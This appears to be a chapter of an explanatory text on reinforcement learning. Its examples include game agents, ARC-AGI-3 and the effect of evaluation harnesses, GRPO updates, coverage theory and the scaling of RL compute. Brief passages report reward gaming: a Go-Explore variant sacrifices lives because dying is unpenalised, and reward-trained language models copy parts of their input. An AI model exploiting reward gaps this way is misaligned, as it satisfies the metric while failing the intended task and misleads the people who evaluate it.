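Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, address the problem of conventions with an agent called Diplodocus. It first learned to imitate players from about 46,000 online games. During self-play, it balances the expected score of an action against how often people would choose it. After enough rounds of search, the probability of an action *a* is approximately proportional to

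τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is its probability under the human imitation policy, Q(a) its expected score and λ the strength of the pull toward human play. Suppose that people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but B's expected score is higher by 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives B a probability of 23%. With λ at 0.01, it gives B more than 99.9%.

Diplodocus models players as differing in λ, so some stay close to typical human play (high λ) and others mainly pursue a high score (low λ). In a match, it usually picks its own actions with a very low λ. It can therefore account for human conventions in the other players' actions without copying human mistakes.

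The agents in the table have the same network design. The Diplodocus agents also use a different equilibrium calculation, which includes the pull toward human play. Their names refer to the lower of the two values of λ used in training.

| Agent | Human data in training | Score against a mix of programs | Score against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting networks | 15% | Not tested |
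| DNVI-NPU | Starting networks, and human-like proposals throughout | 20% | Not tested |
| Diplodocus-High | Starting networks and a constant pull | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Starting networks and a constant pull | 29% | 26% |

As with AlphaStar, starting from human data helped much less than keeping its influence throughout training. In the human tournament, where each game had one program and six people, Diplodocus-High ranked first, Diplodocus-Low third and DORA 32nd among the 43 participants with at least five games. Fifty games per program are too few to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans.

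### Whether human data is necessary

Diplodocus trained without double-oracle search. Its developers found the search unnecessary because the human policy already supplied enough variety, although they don't report a direct comparison. A prior policy used this way replaces a search for actions worth considering. It needs to cover good actions, but it doesn't have to be an expert policy. AlphaStar started above 84% of players and finished above 99.8%.

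An agent can also learn from human games which conventions to expect from other players. DORA beat top players in two-player Diplomacy but struggled in the seven-player game, which has the same map and types of orders. The difficulty came from the other players, and a better search over actions wouldn't reveal which of several workable conventions people use. Bakhtin and colleagues point to the same problem in Hanabi, where players have far fewer possible moves but agents trained by simple self-play still do badly with human partners.

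There is a good case that human data is a convenience in the first of these roles. According to DeepMind (2017), earlier versions of AlphaGo started with thousands of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a Go champion. Go has only a few hundred possible moves per turn, so DORA's two-player result is stronger evidence for large action spaces. But AlphaGo Zero and DORA both used an exact simulator to look ahead and find better actions than their networks suggested. AlphaStar chose its actions without such a search, which may be why it depended so heavily on human games. The Generals.io agent succeeded through plain self-play, though, so a large action space doesn't by itself make either human data or search necessary.

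The argument is much weaker for games that require cooperation with people. Some researchers have trained agents to cooperate with humans without human data, but by 2022 this had worked only in simplified settings.

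## Environments that are hard although the actions are few

Diplomacy and StarCraft II combine enormous action spaces with hidden information and strong opponents, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the number of actions. Games with few actions make these causes easier to separate. Reinforcement learning failed to master several such games for years, which suggests that the number of actions is not the main obstacle.

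### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has 18 joystick actions, about half the number of legal moves in a typical chess position. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to earn the first reward the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump to avoid an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. The key is in the first of 24 rooms. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned many other Atari games, scored 0 after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play.

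DQN estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random actions. Before the first reward, the estimates contain no useful information, so the agent wanders aimlessly. Having only 18 actions hardly helps, because the agent must get a long series of them right by chance to reach that reward.

A UCB-style bonus for rarely seen situations rewards the agent for entering new rooms. But the agent can use up the bonuses near a promising spot, turn to another part of the game and forget how to get back. Random actions on the way back also make it likely to die before it reaches the spot.

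*Go-Explore* (2019) solves both problems with an archive of places the agent has reached. The program treats similar screens as one place and saves the game state for each place. It then repeatedly picks a place from the archive, restores the saved state and explores from there with random actions, adding any new places it finds. In a second phase, a network learns from the best routes until it can also play when the game is less predictable. The archive serves the same purpose as memory did in the ten-stage lock.

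Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points without knowledge specific to the game. When the researchers supplied some easily available knowledge, the average rose to 666,474, and the best run scored over 18 million. The number of actions stayed the same. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million. Each run of its exploration phase used a single machine with 44 processors, a tiny fraction of the number that ran OpenAI Five's games.

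Most real environments can't restore a saved state as an emulator easily can, so the 2020 paper includes a version that trains a policy to walk back to the chosen place. This version learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, because losing a life carried no penalty. It often reached the treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the emulated game then kept it from continuing to the next level. The paper therefore ends each episode at the first death.

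### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that generates a new dungeon for every game, so memorising a route doesn't help. The player has roughly a hundred keyboard commands and must retrieve an amulet from deep in the dungeon, which takes many thousands of moves. If the character dies, the game ends permanently.

In the NetHack Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS 2021 machine-learning conference, participants could either train an agent or write a program by hand to play the game. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that the hand-written programs beat the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning by a large margin, although none came close to winning the game. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that the hand-written programs' median score was more than four times as high.

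To find the cause, Piterbarg and colleagues modified the winning program to record which of its internal strategies it was following at each moment. They used the recordings to train networks that first choose a strategy and then a command. They also tried better network designs and combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Their best agent's median score was 127% above that of earlier neural agents when it learned only from recordings, and 25% above when it could also practise in the game. Scaling alone did not close the gap to the best hand-written programs or to top human players.

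The hand-written programs had the same commands as the learned agents, so the number of commands can't explain the programs' lead. Programmers had already divided the game into strategies and decided when to use each one, whereas a learned agent had to work this out from the score. The score is an imperfect guide, because a player can collect points without getting much closer to the amulet.

Language models start with far more knowledge of the game. *BALROG* (2024) tested them on six game environments without training them or showing them examples of play. They did reasonably well on the easier games but were all very far from solving NetHack, and they did worse when they also received images. These results show how good the models are as prior policies, but not how much reinforcement learning could improve them. The models are also nearly two years old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026),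 a textbook that uses BALROG as an exercise, still says that the reader's agent isn't expected to get a high score in NetHack, but that remark is about student projects and doesn't measure the strongest current models.

### Three routes to a Minecraft diamond

In Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond must first gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and build an iron pickaxe. Every game takes place in a randomly generated world, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. Researchers have reached this goal in three ways, which differ mainly in where the agent's experience comes from.

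For OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT, 2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues paid people to play Minecraft while a program recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements, and trained a network to infer these controls from the picture alone. They used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the play in these videos. Reinforcement learning with rewards for intermediate items improved this policy until it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. Reinforcement learning that started from a random policy achieved almost nothing.

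DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), used no human data. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and trains its policy on sequences the model generates. All the Dreamer agents in the paper's Minecraft experiments found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps per second. Several other algorithms got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

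The world model helps because every observation is a training example, even when there is no reward. A week of play without a diamond still provides plenty of information about how trees, tools and caves behave, but an algorithm that learns only from diamonds can use almost none of it. In one test, the researchers stopped either the rewards or the observations from shaping what the network learned about the environment, and found that Dreamer depended mostly on the observations.

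DreamerV3 chose from 25 simplified actions, while VPT used the ordinary mouse and keyboard. DreamerV3 also received a reward for each intermediate item. Its success therefore doesn't show that a random policy with full controls and a reward only for diamonds would have found any.

Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), uses Minecraft's ordinary controls but never interacts with the game during training. It learns a world model with 2 billion parameters from recordings and then practises inside that model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recorded experience alone, though it did so in fewer than 1% of its attempts. It performed substantially better than VPT's imitation agent while using a hundredth as much data.

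| Agent | Source of experience | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Human video, then practice in the game | Mouse and keyboard | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| DreamerV3 | Up to 100 million steps in the game | 25 simplified actions | Every trained agent found diamonds |
| Dreamer 4 | Recorded play only | Mouse and keyboard | Diamonds in fewer than 1% of attempts |

The results aren't directly comparable. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds, and an agent that finds a diamond once in 58 days of play may still fail in nearly every episode. But the Dreamer 4 paper also compares training methods on the same data. Practice inside the world model made the agent more reliable and faster than imitation did. Even for pure imitation, a network that had first learned to predict the game did better than one that started from Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose model. Practice inside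 a model is useful when an environment is slow or expensive to run, because it needs no new interactions. But the policy can only be as good as the model's predictions, and recordings may contain little information about situations that people rarely enter.

### New levels and new tasks

An agent may also do well in training and fail in a slightly different situation. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Procgen, a set of games with only 15 actions. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 randomly generated levels, then tested them on new ones.

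In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close this gap. Larger networks generalised better. The number of levels needed varied between games that all had the same actions, so it depended on how much the levels differed.

In 2021 DeepMind tried the same approach with whole tasks instead of levels. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the terrain, the objects, the other players and the goals. A goal might be to hold a certain object or to stay out of an opponent's sight. The final agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and each trained for 200 billion steps. They then earned some reward in nearly every new task that was possible, including versions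 of hide and seek and capture the flag.

Earning some reward is a low standard, and the agents often met it by trying things until something worked. XLand also gave them each new task's goal, so they only had to work out how to reach it.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces puzzle games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. This makes seven types of action, or 4,102 actions if each clickable cell counts separately. The foundation kept the action space small so that the difficulty would lie in the games' logic and not in the controls.

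The designers made sure that random play could not solve any level after the first within a million steps. Their standard for accepting a level was that random play should solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts. The first level of each game is easier because it serves as a tutorial, and in one game random play solves it once in 355 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them could finish. Humans can therefore solve 100% of the games in the sense that some people can solve each one, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

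For each level, the score is

(human actions / model's actions)²,

where the human number is roughly the median among people who finished the level. The maximum ratio is 1.15. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point the evaluators stop it. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, a model that plays the first level as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 6.7%.

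When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among frontier models, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. These scores are so far below 6.7% that the models must have failed or wasted most of their actions even on most of the tutorial levels.

StochasticGoose, a much smaller system from Tufa Labs, had done better in a preview contest in 2025. It used reinforcement learning to train a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and concentrated on those. It completed 18 levels and won with a score of 12.58%. The contest had only three hidden games, so this score isn't comparable with the later ones. Still, the method resembles the one that learned to eliminate useless commands in Zork, and it shows how far a search can get in a game with few actions if it avoids the ones that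 do nothing.

### The effect of the harness

A harness is the software that connects a model to an environment. It shows the model each observation, passes on the model's action and determines what the model can see of earlier turns.

OpenAI investigated the official harness after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July 2026. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 42 pictures of the grid at one character per cell.

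OpenAI then ran the public games with two changes. The model kept its reasoning between turns, and when the conversation became too long, the system summarised it (which OpenAI calls compaction) instead of deleting the beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this result with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI used the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for the official scores.

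The foundation's co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings available to every customer and not developed for the benchmark, but he rejected harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a good reason for the distinction. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

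ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. The Standard harness is the same for all companies and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own tools for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives both sets of results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

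| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference, and even the lowest score was far above the best score with the Standard harness. What the model could retain from earlier turns therefore mattered more than how much it reasoned at each turn. The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies, but 99.9% is more relevant for predicting what Astra can do in a product that keeps its reasoning, which is how customers would normally use it.

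Both results are far above 0.50%, and the improvement took about six months while the available actions stayed the same. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. Dreamer also plans with a learned model, but Astra worked out its model within a single attempt.

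The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Because the score is nearly perfect, later models can show progress only by using fewer actions or less money. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

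### What the models had practised

It is much less clear how the models learned to do this. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before each reply or action and to keep that reasoning in the conversation, so the official harness took away earlier reasoning that they had learned to rely on. This explains part of the difference between the harnesses, but not why Astra scored so much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's analysis describes how Astra played, not how OpenAI trained it.

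The private games are meant to differ from the public ones, so that a model can't succeed by memorising those. But a company could generate thousands of similar games and train on them, as Procgen and XLand did. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the colours in those benchmarks' puzzles, although the instructions hadn't mentioned them.

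Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 has raised the same suspicion. ARC Prize attributes the score to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers reinforcement learning on similar puzzles a plausible cause, since Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public, but Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. The best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, although his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

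## Why reinforcement learning works on a language model's vocabulary

A language model that plays an ARC-AGI-3 game has only a few types of action, but it writes its reasoning and each action one token at a time. A long answer takes thousands of choices, each from about 100,000 tokens. Simple policy gradient methods, without search or an exploration bonus, still make language models much better at mathematics, even though the tabular theory suggests that learning over so many choices should be hopeless for an algorithm that explores only by sampling from its own policy.

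### One update in numbers

In GRPO, the model samples a group of answers to the same question and a verifier scores each one. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the rewards in the group determine each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

PPO trains a separate network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, as *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

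Suppose the model samples eight answers, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the six wrong ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

Suppose both correct answers begin with "Let" and all six wrong ones begin with "The". Before the update, "Let" had a probability of 25% and "The" had 70%, while the other 99,998 tokens shared the remaining 5%. The network gives each token a score, and adding *x* to a score multiplies the token's probability by e^*x* before the program rescales the total to 1. With a step size of 1, averaging over the group raises the score of "Let" by 2 × 1.73 / 8 = 0.43 and lowers that of "The" by the same amount. The scores of the unsampled tokens don't change, because the advantages in a group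 add up to zero. "Let" rises to 43% and "The" falls to 51%. The result would be the same if 98 other tokens shared the 5% instead of 99,998. Real updates are much smaller, and they also affect other tokens because all tokens share the network's parameters.

Further into the answers, the texts differ, so each token has to be treated separately. The score of a sampled token with probability *p* changes in proportion to its advantage times (1 − *p*). For the same advantage, the score of a token with a probability of 10% changes 90 times as much as that of a token with a probability of 99%. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes the gradient to explain why training concentrates on low-probability tokens.

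This is crude credit assignment. If a correct answer contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. But such detours also occur in wrong answers, so over many groups their effects tend to cancel out.

### How many tokens the model really chooses from

Researchers at first suspected that the size of the vocabulary was a core cause of unstable training. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) proposed this hypothesis in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, working with GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens, and T5, which has 32,000. Their method, NLPO, adds an action mask to PPO. The mask comes from a slightly older copy of the policy and allows only the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of that copy's probability.

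NLPO's mask helped only a little. When GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, a classifier rated its continuations at 0.489 before reinforcement learning, 0.602 after PPO and 0.611 after NLPO. Tighter masks lowered NLPO's rating to 0.588 when they kept 50% of the probability and 0.579 when they kept 10%. NLPO also did somewhat better than PPO on most of the other tasks. If the size of the vocabulary had been the main obstacle, removing most of it should have made a larger difference.

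The starting model mattered more. It was very bad at two of the tasks, writing a sentence from a set of given words and describing data in a table. On both, training with reward alone did worse than supervised training on examples, and the reward-trained models learned to copy parts of the input.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) measured how a Llama model, after supervised training on conversations, spread probability over its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the first token of an answer, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step, and the top 16 had over 90%. A mask therefore mostly removes tokens that the model would hardly ever pick.

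Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that language models don't need PPO's protections against noisy updates. They tested REINFORCE, a simpler method from 1992, which treats the whole answer as one action and compares its reward with a running average. They also tested RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. In the example with eight answers, RLOO would give each correct answer an advantage of 0.86 and each wrong answer −0.29.

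On a summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred RLOO's summaries to the reference summaries 77.9% of the time, compared with 70.7% for REINFORCE and 67.6% for PPO. On a dialogue task, RLOO scored 64.1% and PPO 32.0%, but PPO's answers averaged about 16 tokens and RLOO's about 61, so the PPO run may have gone wrong. Both tasks had short answers and used rewards from a model of human preferences, so the results don't establish that methods as simple as REINFORCE and RLOO are enough for long reasoning.

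Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express the concentration as a branching factor. For a language model, they define it as

B = e^(average entropy per token),

which is the number of equally likely tokens that would make the model as uncertain as it is on average. On science and mathematics questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, which had learned only to predict text, had a branching factor of 1.35. A version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had 1.23. The sampling settings favoured likely tokens, which lowers both numbers. Even so, pretraining evidently does most of the work of reducing 100,000 options to a few. Later training can narrow the choice much further at the start of an answer, in some cases from 12 to 1.2.

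But a branching factor of 1.3 still leaves about 10^114 typical answers of 1,000 tokens, far too many for any algorithm to try. Pretraining helps because most sampled answers are sensible attempts, and on many questions some are correct.

Many tokens also involve no real decision. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured a million tokens of model reasoning and found that 80% had an entropy below 0.672, less than that of a coin toss. The paper calls the remaining 20% "forking tokens" because the reasoning can branch there. By this measure, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about 200 important choices, which makes credit assignment easier than it would be if every token were an important choice.

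Text is also an unusually convenient environment for reinforcement learning, because each token is added to the text before it, with no hidden state or chance, and the model can attempt the same question as often as necessary. This changes when a model acts in an outside environment. Yang and colleagues simulated a single exchange with such an environment and found that unexpected feedback raised the branching factor.

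### Reward training without worked examples

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models that had already learned from example answers. DeepSeek skipped this stage for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in 2025, and trained it with verifiable rewards directly after pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes the method's two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format. DeepSeek did not score the intermediate reasoning, but models trained this way learned to check their work and reconsider earlier steps.

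Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team later used the same approach on open models in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). The team examined two versions of the base model Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with a recipe called SimpleRL and the other with a recipe called DAPO. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model answered 8% correctly on average, the SimpleRL version 26%, and the DAPO version 45%.

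"Zero" means something different in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a policy that had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. Its success is evidence that reward training can work without a separate set of examples, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can master a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens from scratch.

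### Coverage

The size of the vocabulary matters only if it changes the probability that the model produces a good answer. A model that gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.8 produces the answer about once in 87 attempts, whether its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens or 200,000.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how well the starting model covers good answers with the coverage coefficient,

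C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) for any question *x* and answer *y*,

where π_ref is the policy before reward training and π* is the best policy when training penalises departures from π_ref. C is roughly the number of answers the starting model must produce before a good one turns up by chance.

The best policy gives an answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r/β), where *r* is the answer's reward and β the strength of the penalty. Diplodocus uses a formula of the same form. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that there is only one correct answer, and that β is 0.1:

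- If the starting model is right once in 10,000 attempts, the best policy is right 69% of the time and C is about 6,900.
- If the starting model is right once in 100 million attempts, the best policy is right only 0.02% of the time, because the penalty holds it back. Lowering β to 0.05 raises this to 83%, but C is then about 83 million.

Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage unavoidably makes learning take more work in the worst case. An algorithm that learns by sampling from the model must draw a number of answers proportional to C, up to a limit that depends on β and on the number of features that describe an answer. The only alternative is to obtain rewards for a sizeable fraction of all possible answers. The proof uses an example with one good answer hidden among many that the starting model prefers. The algorithm can find it only by extensive sampling or by an even longer search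 through possible policies.

The paper's own algorithm, SpannerSampling, reduces the number of answers that need scoring. It draws many answers but scores only those that would add enough new information. The number of answers scored then depends on the number of features and not on C, although the number drawn still grows with C. This would help when checking an answer is slow, as with a long program. The guarantee assumes that the policy differs from the starting model only through a weighted sum of fixed features, as it would if training changed only the network's last layer.

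Foster and colleagues also show that an algorithm may need far fewer samples if it can return to a promising partial answer and continue from there, much like the agent with memory in the ten-stage lock. For this result, they assume that the value of a partial answer is a simple function of known features. An algorithm may not be able to tell which partial answers are promising from the final reward alone.

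Coverage matters even more when the learner can't collect new data. Steier notes that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can reliably improve on the policy that produced a fixed dataset if the dataset contains none of the situations a better policy would reach. A language model gives every token some probability, so its coverage is rarely strictly zero. But some sampling methods exclude unlikely tokens, and a token with probability 10^−20 will practically never be sampled.

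### Does training add new abilities?

Reward training makes correct answers more frequent, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. With a large *k*, the test can detect solutions the model produces only rarely.

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with reward-trained versions. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that training often improved pass@1, but at large *k* the trained models did no better than the base models and sometimes did worse.

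For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. Training has raised average pass@1 from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96% for the base model and 50% for the trained model. The trained model is much more useful for a single attempt, although it no longer solves a problem that the base model sometimes could.

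However, success at large *k* doesn't always come from reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts at a problem. Some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses, which would make their abilities look broader than they are.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that new abilities appear only after longer training on more varied problems. A plausible mechanism is that training on easier problems improves coverage of harder ones. Suppose a hard problem takes two unusual steps, each with a probability of 1%, so the base model solves it once in 10,000 attempts. If easier problems reward the first step and training raises its probability to 50%, the model will solve the hard problem once in 200 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in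 LLMs* also argues that the hardest problems need some outside structure before rewards become informative, and proposes a curriculum.

The example also shows how much the answer can depend on *k*. With 1,024 attempts, the base model has only a 10% chance of solving the hard problem, so the trained model appears to have a new ability. With 100,000 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves it too, so training appears only to have made an existing ability more reliable.

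*Sparse but Critical*, a 2026 paper by Qwen researchers, compares the probabilities that models gave to each next token before and after reinforcement learning, using answers written by the trained models. The probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised training on examples changed the probabilities at many more positions.

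The researchers then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's choice of token at some of the positions where the two models differed most.

| Problems and training recipe | Base model alone | Trained model alone | Tokens replaced per answer | Base model with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8% | 26% | 38 (3.9%) | Over 25% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8% | 45% | 280 (7.8%) | Over 44% |
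| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5% | 13% | 13 (1.5%) | Over 14% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5% | 32% | 230 (6.5%) | Over 33% |

Conversely, replacing about 29 of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the base model's choices reduced its accuracy on AIME 2024 to the base model's level. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* reports a similar experiment in which a few replacements again recovered the trained model's accuracy.

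At the token positions that changed most in training, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. This supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects from tokens the base model already ranks highly. The exceptions may still matter, since DAPO promoted unlikely tokens more often than SimpleRL and also improved accuracy more.

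A series of plausible steps can still be extremely unlikely as a whole. If the base model gave each of the 38 replacement tokens a probability of 30%, it would choose all of them about once in 10^20 answers. This estimate exaggerates the difficulty, because many different answers are correct and the base model solves some of the problems unaided. But the base model might still almost never combine the necessary steps, even if each is among its top choices, so the experiment doesn't rule out that training produces solutions the base model would never reach in practice.

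### When the base model almost never succeeds

In a group-based method, a problem provides a signal only if some of the sampled answers are correct and some are wrong. With groups of 16, such a mix becomes rare as the success rate falls.

| Success rate per answer | Groups with at least one correct answer | Answers sampled per such group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | About 10,000 |
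| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | About 1 million |

If Yue and colleagues' result holds generally, longer training of the usual kind will achieve little on the tasks in the bottom rows. Developers would have to supply the first successes some other way, for example with human demonstrations or hints. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* says that rewards are especially rare in subjects or styles of reasoning that are new to the model, and a specialist's unwritten working methods could be one example.

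If longer training and curricula do extend what a model can solve, a success rate near zero is less of a barrier. Developers could start with easier tasks that require some of the same steps and work up to the hard one. But they would need tasks at each level of difficulty and a reliable way to check the results. Each step would also have to be useful on its own, unlike many support orders in Diplomacy.

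The token replacements in *Sparse but Critical* are weaker evidence about tasks that the base model always fails, because the base model already solved 5% to 8% of the AIME problems on average. They suggest that a few better choices can greatly improve a model that sometimes succeeds. For tasks it always fails, there may be no trained model to supply those choices.

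## How much compute and data reward training of language models takes

A model's success rate determines how many answers it must write before rewards can teach it anything, but not how fast its scores then rise or where they stop. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.)

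### An S-shaped curve

In most experiments, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In a typical run, the model generated 16 answers to each of 48 problems on 64 GPUs, and another 16 GPUs used these answers to update the model. An automatic checker gave each answer a reward of 1 or −1. After every 100 updates, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems held out of training.

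The pass rate R on these problems followed an S-shaped curve as compute C increased:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the standard version of ScaleRL, the researchers' recipe, the fitted values are A = 61%, C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours and B = 1.92. The model makes 50% of its possible gain in the first 2,542 GPU-hours, 79% with twice that compute, 93% with four times and 98% with eight times, after which more training of the same kind adds almost nothing.

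The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half and correctly predicted the final result. By their fitted values, the first half had already brought 93% of the possible gain and the second half added only about 5%, which made the prediction easier. Even so, a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data, while the real curve flattened near 65%.

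### What raises the ceiling

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling | Compute for half of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61% | 2,542 GPU-hours |
| Longer answers (up to about 32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 11,272 GPU-hours |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 GPU-hours |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71% | 4,242 GPU-hours |

Three repetitions of the standard run gave slightly different ceilings, so the researchers treat differences of up to 2 points as noise. Longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so a developer who compares recipes only in short runs may pick the one that ends up worse. The larger model performed better than the smaller one after only a sixth as much reward training.

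Some technical details mattered as much as these choices. One program writes the answers and another updates the model. They round numbers differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Calculating the scores behind these probabilities more precisely raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 52% to 61%. Changing the update formula also raised the ceiling considerably.

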